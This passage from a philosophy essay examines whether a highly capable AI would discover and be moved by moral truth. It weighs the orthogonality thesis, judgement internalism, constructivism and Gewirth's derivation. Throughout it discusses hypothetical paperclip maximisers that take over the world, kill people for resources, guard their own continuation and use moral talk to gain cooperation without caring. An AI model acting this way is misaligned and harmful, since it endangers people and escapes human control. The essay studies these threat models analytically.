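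An AI that could discover the moral truth might never look for it. Müller and Cannon point out that people reflect on their goals, sometimes on ethical grounds, and see no reason why a superintelligent agent would not. Häggström agrees that it could, but he is less sure that it would often reflect on its final goals, as opposed to the means of achieving them. He thinks this may depend on how people design it.

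Pain raises a special difficulty, because an AI without feelings might not understand what is bad about it. The AI could know that people dread pain, scream when they are in it and call it bad, just as a woman blind from birth can learn from other people that ripe tomatoes are red.

Lu says that to have an ethics of its own, an AI would have to be able to derive moral principles, form intentions based on them, and revise them on reflection. Lu doesn't require consciousness for any of these, and compares the case with AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players. Professionals study its moves and people credit it with insight into the game, even though it chooses moves by calculating its chance of winning. Lu leaves open whether full moral agency requires consciousness. The analogy is weaker for moral questions about pain, because the rules of Go are enough to determine who has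 won, whether or not anyone feels anything.

If moral knowledge does require feelings, premise 2 becomes easier to defend, since an AI might become very capable without having feelings. The realist could answer that any system intelligent enough to take over the world would be conscious, but that claim is also disputed. Or she could say that an unfeeling AI would want to find out what pleasure was like after hearing people call it good, just as we might want to try an experience that visiting aliens recommended. But we would want to try it because we already care about having good experiences, whereas a paperclip maximiser would try pleasure only if it expected to get more paperclips by doing so.

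### Error theory, subjectivism and expressivism

If error theory is true, there are no moral truths for an AI to discover, so none could change its goals. An AI might spare people because it falsely believed that killing was wrong. But a more capable system should be less prone to such mistakes, so an error theorist has no reason to expect greater intelligence to make an AI kinder.

Subjectivists believe in moral truths, but only in truths about speakers' own attitudes. A paperclip maximiser could agree that most people disapprove of killing. But if it used "wrong" to describe its own attitudes, it would call a killing wrong only if the killing wasted steel it could make into paperclips.

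Müller and Cannon imagine a greatly improved AlphaGo. People who warn of catastrophe seem to suppose that it could think "I should kill all humans because that would improve my chances of winning" but not "Killing all humans has negative utility, everything else being equal". Müller and Cannon object that this line between possible and impossible thoughts is arbitrary. Häggström replies that being able to consider a claim is different from being able to conclude that it is true. A superintelligence could consider whether the moon is made of green cheese, but it would be less likely than we are to believe it. If the program cares only about winning at Go, and "negative utility" means fewer wins, then killing everyone has no negative utility when it makes no difference to the number of wins, and the program would be intelligent enough to reject the claim.

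Häggström notices that this reply seems to assume subjectivism. That makes it a poor answer to Müller and Cannon if they are realists, but it explains well why premise 2 is true if subjectivism is true.

Expressivists can accept the argument even though they usually accept judgement internalism. On their view, judging that killing is wrong consists at least partly in being against killing, so an AI that sincerely judged it wrong to kill people would have some motive not to. But a paperclip maximiser need not make that judgement. It could learn how people use the word "wrong", predict what they would apply it to, and write a persuasive case against killing without being against killing itself. If expressivism is true, this AI does not really share our moral judgements, and internalism gives us no reason to think that it would come to share them.

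Better reasoning need not change this. As Lu notes, some noncognitivists explain moral reasoning as a logic of attitudes. If you are against stealing, and against helping others do what you are against, consistency requires you to be against helping someone steal. But this logic only connects attitudes an agent already has, so it can't give a moral attitude to an agent that has none.

A paperclip maximiser that reflected on its goals would still judge them by how many paperclips each would produce, so it would usually keep the goal it had. Häggström describes an exception, in which a more powerful AI orders the paperclip maximiser to adopt the goal of preserving ecosystems. The stronger AI will destroy it and every paperclip it finds if it refuses, but will build and maintain a heap of 10<sup>17</sup> paperclips if it obeys. The paperclip maximiser would rewrite its own goal because doing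 so would lead to more paperclips. An AI's final goal could therefore change even if there were no moral truths, though in this case only because another agent had the power to threaten it.

### Humean constructivism and the coherent Caligula

Constructivism lies between realism and anti-realism. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, its appeal is that it promises to explain how truths about what we should do can be independent of our actual judgements and still bind us. For AI, the important question is whether "us" includes every possible agent.

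On Street's Humean constructivism, a person's reasons are whatever follows from his values once he has corrected his factual mistakes and resolved his conflicts by his own standards. He can be wrong about his reasons, because he may not have worked out what his values imply. For example, a man who values both his health and smoking may find on reflection that he has most reason to quit. But different agents start from different values, and Street thinks that nothing in the activity of valuing itself makes them converge.

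Street's view implies that the coherent Caligula, an example from the philosopher Allan Gibbard, has most reason to torture people. Critics regard this as a refutation. Street responds in part by separating what we call moral reasons from the reasons an agent has overall. We can then say that Caligula is morally monstrous while admitting that nothing in his own outlook counts against the torture. We can also lock him up, since our reasons come from our own values.

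A paperclip maximiser might be even more coherent than some of the usual examples, such as Parfit's man. *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) explains Street's observation that if his preferences change at midnight, the man on Monday and the man on Tuesday are effectively at war. On Monday he may go to some trouble to make sure the agony falls on Tuesday, and on Tuesday he regrets it. A paperclip maximiser wants the same thing every day, so it has no such conflict. If Humean constructivism is true, the maximiser has different reasons from ours, and premise 2 stands.

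Street ties valuing something to judging that one has reason to pursue it. The agent in the Arbital article asks only factual questions, so it may not make any such judgement. In that case, it would have no reasons under Humean constructivism, and the view would imply nothing about what it ought to do, but the agent would be just as dangerous.

Some more ambitious Humeans hope to show that making evaluations commits any social being to certain reasons. Even if they succeed, their argument might not apply to a paperclip maximiser, since it could deal with people constantly without evaluating anything in the way that social beings do. Kantian constructivism is the hard case for premise 2, because it might imply that morality binds even a paperclip maximiser, just because it is an agent.

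### The charge of relativism

Müller and Cannon think the argument may need relativism to reach its conclusion. They hold that an AI with general intelligence could reflect on its goals and improve them. A defender could deny this by holding that any goal is as good as any other, so reflection has nothing to discover. She could then keep the orthogonality thesis even for very general intelligence. But Müller and Cannon think extinction would then be a risk only in her own ethics, and she could not even discuss the matter with someone whose ethics welcomed extinction. They add that nobody who makes the argument has stated the relativist assumption openly or justified it.

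The defender doesn't need the assumption. Premise 2 is about whether an AI's goals could be dangerous, and they could be even if they were worse than ours. A burglar can know that his goals are worse than a nurse's and still break into a house. Müller and Cannon consider an AI that has moral insight but no moral motivation, and ask whether a superintelligent AI without motivation is possible and whether it would pose a threat. But a paperclip maximiser without moral motivation would still have a very strong motive to make paperclips.

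Evidence that AI systems had developed an ethics very different from ours would not establish relativism either. Lu points out that even if humans and AI agreed on very few moral questions, some moral claims could still be true for everyone, because one side could be mistaken.

Häggström defends the argument and is highly sceptical of realism. He calls Müller and Cannon's description of people like him "a pretty bad straw man" and says he discusses the pros and cons of ethical positions almost every day. He also cites the expressivist Simon Blackburn, who points out that "it is true that it is raining" adds nothing to "it is raining". Similarly, saying it is true that you mustn't stomp on babies adds little except emphasis. Blackburn is as certain as any realist that stomping on babies is wrong.

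This is a good reply for expressivists. An expressivist can sincerely say that human extinction would be terrible, give reasons, and tell someone who welcomes it that he is wrong. She need not add "according to my ethics", because she is talking about extinction, not her ethics. A realist believes there is something more behind her own claim, but this won't necessarily help her persuade someone who wants humanity to die out.

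Blackburn's reply doesn't help error theorists, who still can't accept premise 5 as it stands. It also doesn't help subjectivists, who have to allow that the claims of someone who fears extinction and someone who welcomes it may both be true. To answer Müller and Cannon on every metaethical view, the defender has to change premise 5 or explain its purpose.

### Two ways to repair premise 5

One repair is to define the catastrophe without value words, for example as the death of nearly all human beings or the permanent loss of human control over the future. Premises 1 to 4 then lead to a prediction that people can accept or reject whatever they think about ethics. An error theorist, a utilitarian and someone who hopes for the catastrophe could all agree that its probability is 10 per cent. In that sense the risk is the same for everyone, because whether the catastrophe happens doesn't depend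 on whose ethics is used to judge it.

A purely descriptive definition of catastrophe is hard to write. Müller and Cannon distinguish existential risk from the broader category of catastrophic risk, which includes very large and lasting damage that may not end the species. But "damage" is a value word. "Loss of control" also needs care. If people freely voted to let a wise AI run the economy, and their descendants could never take control back, some readers would call that a catastrophe and others a success. Whoever writes the definition has to decide which cases to include, and her values will probably affect that decision. But people with other values can still estimate how likely the defined event is.

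The descriptive definition also leaves out any reason to act, so premise 5 has to supply one. The other repair is to appeal to what the audience already wants. Most people want to go on living, want their children to live, and want some say in what happens to them. If advanced AI threatens all this, they have something to gain by preventing the catastrophe. An error theorist can use this argument, because it relies only on the claim that preventing the catastrophe is a means to what people want.

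Some philosophers would think this repair gives up too much. Parfit's *Normativity* (2006) begins with a young Swiss guest of Richard Hare who read Camus and concluded in despair that nothing matters. Hare suggested that he ask what the word "matters" means or does. Hare thought we use it to express concern, and his guest was obviously concerned about many things. Parfit thought this was not enough. He believed that unless there are truths about what we have reason to care about, things may matter *to* us but nothing really matters.

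The argument for AI catastrophe doesn't require anyone to settle which metaethical view is correct. A parent who agrees with Hare and a parent who agrees with Parfit can both want their children to survive and support the same precautions. But an appeal to existing aims won't persuade someone who doesn't care whether humanity survives, or who wants it to end. A realist can say that this person is making a moral mistake, but a defender of the argument who wants to remain neutral has to admit that it gives this person no reason to help.

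The two repairs work best together, with the prediction using a descriptive definition and the advice appealing to shared aims. Neither repair helps with premise 2, on which metaethical views don't divide along the usual realist and anti-realist lines. Externalist realists and error theorists can both accept it, while a realist who accepts all four conditions has to reject it.

| View | Premise 2: could a very capable AI have goals that leave no room for people? | Premise 5: would the outcome be terrible, and ought people to prevent it? |
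| --- | --- | --- |
| Naturalist realism with externalism | Yes | Yes, if the moral facts favour human survival |
| Non-naturalist realism | Yes, unless all four conditions hold | Yes, if the moral truths favour human survival |
| Realism with all four conditions | No | Yes, though moral truth would prevent it |
| Error theory | Yes | Not as a moral claim, but people can still want to prevent it |
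| Subjectivism | Yes | Yes, when said by someone who disapproves of it |
| Expressivism | Yes | Yes, and someone who disapproves of it can say so without qualification |
| Humean constructivism | Yes | Yes, for agents whose values support it |
| Kantian constructivism | Disputed | Yes, if agency commits everyone to valuing humanity |

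## Must an AI that judges an act wrong be moved not to do it?

A realist who rejects premise 2 has to show that knowing the moral truth would give every capable agent a motive to act on it. Judgement internalism, the view that nobody can sincerely judge an act wrong without being at least a little reluctant to do it, seems to be the theory she needs. If it is true, an AI that knew killing was wrong would have to be at least a little reluctant to kill.

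### The argument from internalism

Dung takes the argument from Häggström's *Challenges to the Omohundro-Bostrom framework for AI motivations* (2019), which looks for weaknesses in the orthogonality thesis from four directions, one of them moral realism. It has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Some moral truths do not depend on what anyone thinks, and one of them is that killing people for their atoms is wrong.
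2. Agents can come to know such truths, and a superintelligence would.
3. An AI that knows killing is wrong judges that killing is wrong.
4. Whoever judges an act wrong is at least somewhat motivated not to do it.
5. So a superintelligence would be at least somewhat motivated not to kill.

Many philosophers accept internalism, and many accept realism. In a 2020 survey that Dung cites, about 41 per cent of specialists in metaethics leaned towards internalism. Dung thinks realists are especially likely to be externalists, so fewer philosophers probably accept both internalism and realism.

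Even if every premise is true, the conclusion is weaker than the realist needs. Let *m* be the strength of the AI's motive not to kill, and *g* the strength of its desire for the extra paperclips that killing would get it. Internalism implies only that *m* > 0. To be safe, we need *m* > *g* in every capable AI, whenever killing would get it more paperclips. Bostrom made this point when he replied that a stronger desire could outweigh a moral belief.

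The realist can't close the gap by holding that moral motivation is as strong as the judge's confidence. On that view, a superintelligence would be certain that killing was wrong, so it would be strongly opposed to killing. But a nurse at the end of a double shift may be as sure as ever that she ought to check on her last patient, and much less inclined to do it. Björklund, Björnsson and colleagues (2011), in *Recent Work on Motivational Internalism*, report that Nick Zangwill uses cases of reduced motivation to argue against a strict proportion between confidence and motivation. Even if the proportion held, *m* would be larger in a more confident AI, but we still wouldn't know how *m* compares with *g*.

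### Conditional internalism

Premise 4 covers every judge in every state of mind, and many internalists now think this is too strong because of cases such as severe depression. The usual repair, as Björklund and colleagues state it, is that necessarily, if a person judges that she morally ought to do something, she is at least somewhat motivated to do it *if she is C*. Philosophers have mostly replaced C with "psychologically normal", "morally perceptive" or "practically rational".

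The first two conditions don't help the realist much. If "psychologically normal" means working as a healthy human mind works, an AI need not be psychologically normal. If being morally perceptive means seeing what is right in a way that moves you, then assuming that a superintelligence would be morally perceptive already assumes that it would be moved. Practical rationality is more promising, because most people would expect a superintelligence to be rational.

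The model here is the practicality requirement that Michael Smith defended in *The Moral Problem* (1994), which says that someone who judges that it is right for her to do something is either motivated to do it or practically irrational. Strandberg (2024) reconstructs his argument in *Smith on the Practicality and Objectivity of Moral Judgments*. If an act is right, there is a reason to do it, and what we have reason to do is what we would want ourselves to do if we were fully rational. For Smith, being fully rational means having no false beliefs and all the relevant true ones, and deliberating correctly, so that our desires form a coherent and unified set. So a woman who judges that she ought to keep her promise believes that she would want to keep it if she were fully rational. If she has no desire to keep it, she lacks a desire that she thinks she would have if she were fully rational,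 which Smith calls a kind of incoherence.

For an AI, this argument is better than merely asserting that moral judgements motivate. An AI would be incoherent by its own standards if it believed a fully rational version of itself would refuse to kill, but itself had no wish to refuse. We can imagine a capable system noticing this mismatch and correcting it.

But the AI first has to form the belief. Suppose a paperclip maximiser asks what it would want if it were fully informed and its desires were perfectly coherent. It may well conclude that it would want paperclips. Then it doesn't judge killing wrong in Smith's sense, and there is no mismatch to correct. In his book, Smith avoided this result by claiming that all fully rational agents would converge on the same desires. In *Rethinking the Moral Problem* (2024), he grants that people can want very different things without any apparent failure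 of coherence, and he says that the route he took in the book "leads to a dead end". He now hopes to derive moral requirements from what it is to be an agent, which is a different and more ambitious argument.

The requirement can also become trivial. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Adina Roskies's objection that if being practically rational just means wanting to do what you judge best, then it is true by definition that practically rational people want to do what they judge best. We couldn't use that to predict how a superintelligence would behave. The realist needs a meaning of "rational" that doesn't already include being moved by moral judgements, and a reason to think very capable systems would be rational in that sense.

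### Amoralists, human and artificial

Externalists think the search for the right condition is a mistake. David Brink objects that internalism makes the amoralist inconceivable, when we seem able to conceive of him easily. Sigrún Svavarsdóttir's example is a man called Patrick, who apparently makes the same moral judgements as other people but shows no sign of being inclined to act on them. One explanation is that he means what he says and doesn't care. Svavarsdóttir argues that internalists rule this explanation out in advance, and so owe us a reason for doing so.

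A commentary in the Brown Electronic Article Review Service replies that internalists are trying to explain a pattern in how people behave, and Patrick is only one case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the pattern with Jones, who joins protests outside an abortion clinic until Thomson persuades her that abortion is permissible. We then expect Jones to stop protesting. Internalists can explain why her motives change with her judgement, and can then look for a way to deal with Patrick.

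Externalists explain Jones differently. They say she has a standing desire to do what is right, and her new judgement changes what that desire leads her to do. Smith objects that a good person cares directly about her friends and about justice, and that caring only about doing the right thing, whatever it turns out to be, is a kind of fetish. Svavarsdóttir answers that a good person can do both. On the externalist explanation, a moral judgement changes what an AI does only if the AI already has the desire to do what is right, so somebody would have to give it that desire. This might be possible, and Lu argues that even an externalist can accept that an AI might commit itself to acting on its own moral judgements. But those judgements would not protect people without the commitment.

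Svavarsdóttir also suggests that amoralists seem strange because we expect people who bother to make moral judgements to have some commitment to morality, and that the strangeness should fade once we have another explanation of why they bother. It is still somewhat unclear why Patrick does, but explanations are easy to find for an AI. One that cared nothing for morality might still regularly make moral judgements because its developers trained it to answer questions about ethics, or because it had learned that people cooperate more readily with a machine that talks about right and wrong. An amoralist is therefore easier to believe in when it is a machine.

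Internalists' standard answer, which comes from Hare, is that Patrick uses "wrong" in an "inverted commas" sense, to mean something like "what other people call wrong". A criminal who hopes for a shorter sentence may tell the judge he knows what he did was "wrong", referring to the court's standards without accepting them. Svavarsdóttir and others find this answer ad hoc when internalists apply it to every apparent amoralist. But it seems quite natural for an AI, which could use "wrong" as a label for whatever people condemn.

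Some internalists concede more. Consider a woman who has worked for twenty years to help the sick and poor because she thought she ought to. One day she decides that she has done enough. She still thinks that she and others in her position ought to help, but the thought no longer moves her, and she isn't depressed. It is hard to deny that her moral judgement is the same as before. Defenders of what Björklund and colleagues call deferred internalism accept this. They require only that her judgement be suitably connected to judgements that do come with motivation, such as her own earlier ones or, on some versions, those of her community.

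A communal version of deferred internalism would also allow for dangerous AI systems. An AI might learn its moral vocabulary from a human community in which moral judgements usually motivate people. On this view, that connection might be enough for the AI to genuinely judge that killing is wrong, even if the judgement had never moved it. Premise 4 would then be false of this AI, even though a form of internalism was true.

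Intuitions about amoralists do not settle who is right. Bromwich (2013) traces internalism to common-sense morality but notes that the apparent counterexamples also come from ordinary experience. When Shaun Nichols asked non-philosophers about psychopaths, most thought that psychopaths could understand moral requirements without being moved by them. Björklund and colleagues mention that different philosophers may have different concepts of moral judgement. If so, part of the dispute is about which states of mind to call moral judgements.

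### An AI that makes no moral judgements

In reply to the argument, Dung grants the strongest ordinary version of internalism, with no condition attached, and argues that it still gives us no protection. Internalism is a claim about what counts as a moral judgement, and it doesn't predict what moral judgements will cause an agent to do.

In Jon Tresan's analogy, a planet necessarily orbits a star, but only because we don't call an object a planet unless it does. Planets have no inner nature that forces them to orbit. Calling a rock a planet wouldn't keep it in orbit, because if it drifted away it would stop being a planet. Similarly, an AI might say that killing is wrong and then, without hesitation, turn everyone into paperclips. The strong internalist will say that it never sincerely judged killing to be wrong, but as Dung remarks, "This is not comforting."

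His reading of internalism is the usual one. Wallace (2001), for example, describes it as a constraint that philosophers place on accounts of what a moral judgement is. A few philosophers treat it as a claim to test by experiment, but experiments on people would show at most that moral judgements reliably motivate humans. We would need further evidence to extend that result to a machine with a different kind of mind.

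An opponent can still object to Dung's reply. If an AI that is unmoved makes no real moral judgements, then it seems not to know the moral truths, if there are any. But a superintelligence is supposed to surpass people in virtually every field. The opponent can therefore say that a machine without the moral knowledge ordinary people have is not a superintelligence, and that a real superintelligence would make real moral judgements and be moved by them.

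How good this rejoinder is depends on what the unmoved AI lacks. On Tresan's version of internalism, it may lack no information. It could have exactly the belief that a good person has when she thinks killing is wrong, and that belief would fail to count as a moral one only because no motivation came with it. Other internalists, such as John McDowell, think that anyone who sees a situation properly is moved by what she sees. If they are right, the unmoved AI has failed to see the situation properly.

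The opponent could then win the argument by definition, by refusing to call any machine a superintelligence until it had moral knowledge. But that definition wouldn't protect anyone from a machine that surpassed people in engineering, strategy and persuasion and fell short only in ethics. Dung notes that an AI superior in some strategically important fields could plausibly overpower humanity without being a superintelligence.

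The rejoinder matters only if the opponent can show that lacking this moral knowledge would make the AI weaker. But to have power over people, an AI seems to need only accurate predictions of what they will call wrong. An anthropologist can learn a village's taboos well enough to judge new cases as the villagers would, yet not follow those taboos when she goes home.

The opponent has two replies. The first draws on the view of some realists that moral facts help explain events, as when injustice leads to revolt. On this view, an AI that could not recognize injustice would be surprised by revolutions. But if injustice consists in natural facts about who suffers and who benefits, the AI can keep track of those facts, and it might predict the revolt better than the rebels did. The second reply is that nobody can reliably tell which new acts people will find cruel without sharing some of their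 concern about cruelty. The anthropologist is evidence against this, but not conclusive, because she can draw on her own moral concerns. If this reply is right, an unmoved AI would make some mistakes about people, but the opponent would still have to show that these mistakes were bad enough to stop it.

Dung reasonably demands that anyone who wants to refute the orthogonality thesis in this way show that having certain final goals is a precondition for having or learning certain problem-solving abilities. Internalism alone doesn't show that.

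### Universal moral motivation

A realist could drop judgement internalism and adopt universal moral motivation, the view that moral truth moves every agent who understands it. The two views are easy to confuse. Suppose that eating meat is wrong and dancing is not. A judgement internalist expects anyone who thinks eating meat is wrong to be somewhat reluctant to do it. She also expects a puritan who mistakenly thinks dancing is wrong to be somewhat reluctant to dance, because her theory applies to moral judgements whether or not they are true. Universal moral motivation applies only to moral truths, so it implies nothing about the puritan's reluctance to dance. It does imply that the wrongness of eating meat would move anyone who understood it, including a machine that had never cared about animals.

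Arbital draws a similar contrast. On the common view, roughly, if I say that something is right, part of what I am claiming is that it motivates *me*. On the universal view, what is right must by definition motivate everyone who knows that it is right. This second view contradicts the orthogonality thesis, and the article lists six ways to respond to the conflict:

- There is a hidden flaw in the reasoning about paperclip maximisers.
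- A paperclip maximiser isn't really intelligent, even if it builds Dyson spheres, which are vast structures for collecting a star's energy.
- It doesn't truly understand what is right, even if it can predict with extreme accuracy what people will say and think about right and wrong.
- It isn't an intact mind, and the defect makes it less capable.
- Nothing is right or wrong, because a true moral argument would have to convince everyone, and no moral argument convinces a paperclip maximiser.
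- Universal moral motivation is false, at least as a claim about how minds will actually behave.

We would be safer only if the machine had a hidden flaw or lost some capability. Refusing to call it intelligent, or to say that it understands morality, doesn't stop it from building Dyson spheres, so Dung's uncomforting conclusion still stands. The nihilist response is worse, because it gives up morality and leaves the danger in place. The article also argues that this response undermines itself. It demands that values convince everyone, but a paperclip maximiser doesn't care whether its own goal would do so, and therefore the demand itself doesn't convince everyone.

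Most philosophers never held universal moral motivation, so they lose nothing by giving it up. Someone who does hold it has to decide what "understands" means. If understanding a moral truth includes being moved by it, the view is true of every possible machine and rules out none. If understanding is something we could check separately, such as the ability to explain the truth, apply it to new cases and answer objections, the view is a bold prediction about every mind that anyone could build.

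The Arbital article challenges the bold prediction with agents that it says we can already describe in mathematical formulas. These agents have enormous computing power, are larger than their environments, and optimize any goal we specify. According to the article, claims about what all possible minds must do are plainly false of them. But a believer in universal moral motivation can answer that nothing in the formulas shows that such an agent understands morality. The article also admits that the simplest of these agents can't modify themselves, so self-reflection could in theory make a difference. The formulas are therefore evidence against the idea that every powerful optimizer ends up moral, but much weaker evidence against the idea that every agent with moral understanding does.

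### Recognized reasons

Another version of the argument avoids the word "wrong". A person can judge that it would be right to keep a promise without judging that she has any reason to keep it. She may never have thought about how the two are connected, or she may ask, as sceptics do, why she should be moral. Her moral judgement may therefore not lead her to act. But if an AI concluded that it had *decisive reason* to give up its goal, it would seem that this judgement must lead it to act, because there would be no further question about why it should care.

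According to Derek Parfit and others, to be rational is to respond to the reasons you are aware of. An AI that saw decisive reason to stop making paperclips and carried on would therefore be irrational. T. M. Scanlon similarly holds that a rational person who judges that she has conclusive reason to do something will normally form the intention to do it, without needing a separate desire. If a superintelligence saw such reasons and was rational, it would stop making paperclips.

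Some philosophers doubt that judgements about reasons have this power. According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Smith draws an argument for internalism from Scanlon's work, then uses Hume to reject it. Smith also points to perverse agents, who are moved to act by the very considerations they know count against acting. A man might smash his brother's guitar *because* his brother loves it, even though he knows that this is a reason not to.

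Parfit can call this man irrational, and he may be right. But if being rational just means responding to the reasons you are aware of, then a rational AI would by definition stop when it saw decisive reason to. We would still have to show that a very capable AI would be rational in this demanding sense, and that it would form beliefs about reasons at all.

A superintelligence would probably have better self-control than people do, but that doesn't show it would be rational, in the sense of acting on the decisive reasons it recognises. People usually ignore such reasons out of weakness of will. A smoker who knows she has decisive reason to stop lights another cigarette because she partly wants to stop but can't manage it. A paperclip maximiser that recognised a decisive reason to spare people would have no such struggle. The reason would play no part in how it chose, so better self-control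 would only make it more reliable at making paperclips.

### Pain on future Tuesdays

The best example for the reasons version is Parfit's man who does not care about any pain he will feel on a future Tuesday. If he is irrational, as Parfit thinks, people can be irrational in what they care about without being mistaken about the facts.

Some critics of the orthogonality thesis argue that if ordinary people can see that the day of the week makes no difference to the badness of pain, a mind far more intelligent than ours should see it too. They think such a mind should also see that happiness is worth pursuing and paperclips are not, and act accordingly. They add that being able to imagine a brilliant paperclip maximiser proves little, because we can also imagine a brilliant scientist who rejects evolution, yet we would expect a superintelligence to accept evolution.

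Arbital's reply about arithmetic also applies here. Rejecting evolution leads to bad predictions, for example about how bacteria become resistant to drugs, but wanting paperclips doesn't have to lead to bad predictions.

The critics have a better argument from human history. Evolution shaped us to survive and reproduce, yet by reflecting we can see that indifference to Tuesdays is irrational, and people have reasoned their way out of prejudices that began as disgust. So reflection can apparently overrule what a mind was built to want. Dung suggests in reply that an AI's final goal may be like our basic biological drives, since people don't revise their goal of eating or breathing. Hunger strikers are an exception, but they overrule the drive to eat for the sake of something else they care about. Many people who overcome a prejudice also seem to do so because they already cared about fairness,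 or about someone the prejudice hurt. A paperclip maximiser has no other concern that could override its goal.

Even if the critics are right that Parfit's man is mistaken to be indifferent to pain on future Tuesdays, his mistake concerns only *his own* pain. An AI that learned from it might conclude that its own future pleasures and pains matter equally, whatever the day, and still care nothing about ours. Parfit also argued that the line between oneself and others is less important than people suppose, but Henry Sidgwick thought that a person could rationally give priority to her own good. The AI would have to agree with Parfit on this point before its reasoning made anyone else safer.

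A closer parallel to the man is an AI that wants as many paperclips as possible but gives no value to any made on a Tuesday. Its goal is as arbitrary as his. Reflection could make the goal more precise, for example by settling how to treat time zones. But the AI would drop the Tuesday exception only if doing so led to more paperclips on the other six days, which it would not. It would keep the exception and use Tuesdays to service its machines and bring in steel.

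Parfit could call this AI deeply irrational, but even if he were right, it would still be dangerous. It is less clear that anyone could build it. Evidence is a reason for believing something, and an agent that ignored evidence would be very bad at making paperclips. If a mind uses the same ability to respond to reasons for belief and reasons for action, then an AI too irrational to give up a pointless goal might also be too irrational to take over the world. Parfit describes his man as perfectly sensible about everything except Tuesdays, which suggests that a mind can respond well to one kind of reason and badly to the other, but the man is imaginary, so the example doesn't show that such a mind could exist.

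## Does being a rational agent already commit an AI to morality?

Parfit's man can exist only if a mind can reason well about facts and badly about what to want. Kantians doubt that these two kinds of reasoning can be separated so easily. They hold that anything that acts for reasons has already accepted some moral requirements, whatever its goals, and contradicts itself if it ignores them.

Kantianism poses a bigger problem than realism for a neutral argument for AI catastrophe. To resist the argument, a realist has to show that a capable AI would discover the moral truths and that knowing them would motivate it to act on them. A Kantian expects both to follow from agency itself. The AI could work out its moral commitments by thinking about its own planning, and its existing purposes would give it a motive to honour them. If morality can be derived from agency in this way, a paperclip maximiser's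 own pursuit of paperclips commits it to leaving people alone.

### Gewirth's derivation

The most explicit derivation is in *Reason and Morality* (1978), by the American philosopher Alan Gewirth. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alan Gewirth (1912-2004)*, he called his theory "a modified naturalism", so he is not a constructivist by his own label, but he shares the Kantian aim of getting morality out of agency as such. A paperclip maximiser that followed his argument would reason like this:

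1. I act in order to get more paperclips.
2. Getting more paperclips is good, by whatever standard I use.
3. I can't pursue paperclips, or anything else, without freedom and well-being, so these are necessary goods for me.
4. I must have them, so other agents ought not to take them away.
5. That is, I have a right to them.
6. I have this right because I am an agent with purposes.
7. So every agent with purposes has the same right.
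8. So I ought to respect the freedom and well-being of human beings, who are agents too.

"Good" in step 2 means only "worth achieving", by a standard that need not be moral or even sensible. A burglar thinks getting into the house is good in this sense. The agent in the Arbital article, which asks only factual questions, might not accept step 2 even in this sense, because it picks the plan with the most expected paperclips without judging that paperclips are worth having. Gewirth would probably answer that its choices show that it does make this judgement. But if judging something good just means choosing it, it is hard to see how duties could follow from the judgement.

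Freedom in step 3 means controlling one's own behaviour by unforced choice. Well-being has three levels: what an agent needs to act at all, such as life and health; what it needs to avoid becoming less effective, such as not being robbed or lied to; and what it needs to become more effective, such as education and wealth. At these three levels, an AI would need electricity, honest suppliers and more computing power. Kornai (2014), in *Bounding the impact of AGI*, counts these goods among the instrumental goals that Bostrom describes in his work on AI risk. So someone who accepts premise 4 of the catastrophe argument, that a capable AI would protect itself and gather resources, can hardly object to step 3.

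She can point out, though, that the maximiser values its freedom and well-being only as long as they lead to more paperclips. Once it had turned everything else within reach into paperclips, it would melt down its own machinery to make the last few.

Gewirth claims that every agent must *hold* that agents have rights, or contradict itself, which is weaker than claiming to prove that they have them. He hopes to get around Hume's point about "is" and "ought" by moving from one judgement that an agent can't avoid to the next, rather than from a fact about agents to a duty. For predicting an AI, the weaker conclusion would be enough, because what an AI does depends on what it accepts.

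### From needing something to having a right to it

Most of the problems are in steps 4 and 5. Alasdair MacIntyre, the best-known critic, agrees that a rational agent must want the things it needs in order to act. But he says that the idea of a right is new here, and that Gewirth hasn't justified introducing it. If I have a right to something, other people ought not to stop me from having it, but nothing about what they ought to do follows from my merely needing it.

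A little notation shows where the maximiser could get off. Let O<sub>a</sub>(*p*) mean that *p* has to be the case if agent *a* is to achieve its purposes. The maximiser, *m*, needs each human being, *h*, to leave it alone, so it accepts

O<sub>m</sub>(*h* does not interfere with *m*).

It should also accept that the same is true of every other agent, which gives

O<sub>h</sub>(*m* does not interfere with *h*).

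This means that people need the maximiser to leave them alone. The maximiser knows that, which may be why it expects them to resist. Gewirth needs O<sub>m</sub>(*m* does not interfere with *h*) to get to step 8, but nothing in the earlier steps changes the subscript on O from *h* to *m*.

Gewirth would say that the "ought" in step 4 is not tied to one agent's purposes in this way. He argues that if the maximiser denies that others ought to leave it alone, it accepts that they may interfere, and it can't accept that while also holding that it must have its freedom. But an agent could instead make no judgements about what others may or ought to do. A general who needs a bridge to stay standing can post guards without believing that the enemy has a duty to spare it or is entitled to blow it up. The agent can treat every threat like this, and it seems to contradict nothing.

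Gewirth also replies that the right in step 5 is only prudential. The agent claims it because of its own needs, and it becomes a moral right only in a later step. This is a good answer to the charge that he slips morality in early, but it makes the later step harder. If the maximiser's claim rests entirely on its own needs, the argument gives other agents no reason to honour it, and gives the maximiser no reason to honour their matching claims.

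Critics also dispute the move from step 6 to step 7. *Reason and Morality*, a critique that borrows the title of Gewirth's book, denies that being an agent is the only ground an agent could give for its claim. The maximiser might claim freedom because it is an agent that makes paperclips, and people don't make enough of them to qualify. But Gewirth argues that an agent that gave such a special ground would have to admit that, without that ground, it would have no right to freedom. He thinks no agent can admit this, because it would still need freedom for whatever it was then trying to do.

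This argument is more persuasive about people than about the maximiser. A woman who stopped caring about her career would still want to be free. But if someone changed the maximiser's goal to staples, the resulting machine would use steel needed for the original goal, so the present maximiser would prefer that machine to be switched off. It can therefore readily accept that a version of itself with another goal should have no freedom at all.

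Gewirth still has able defenders. *The Dialectical Necessity of Morality*, by the legal philosopher Deryck Beyleveld, sorts the published criticisms and answers them one by one. Its publisher promises that readers can finally see that the argument is valid. *If You Can Understand This Essay, Then You Have Moral Rights* is by a philosophy professor who found MacIntyre's objections convincing until reading an article in which Gregory Walters argued that MacIntyre had attacked a position Gewirth didn't hold. The professor then read Gewirth's book for the first time and concluded that Gewirth was right. These defenders are in the minority. I think the objection about whose "ought" it is survives their defences, and it applies with special force to a machine that has never needed the word.

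### Kornai's guarantee

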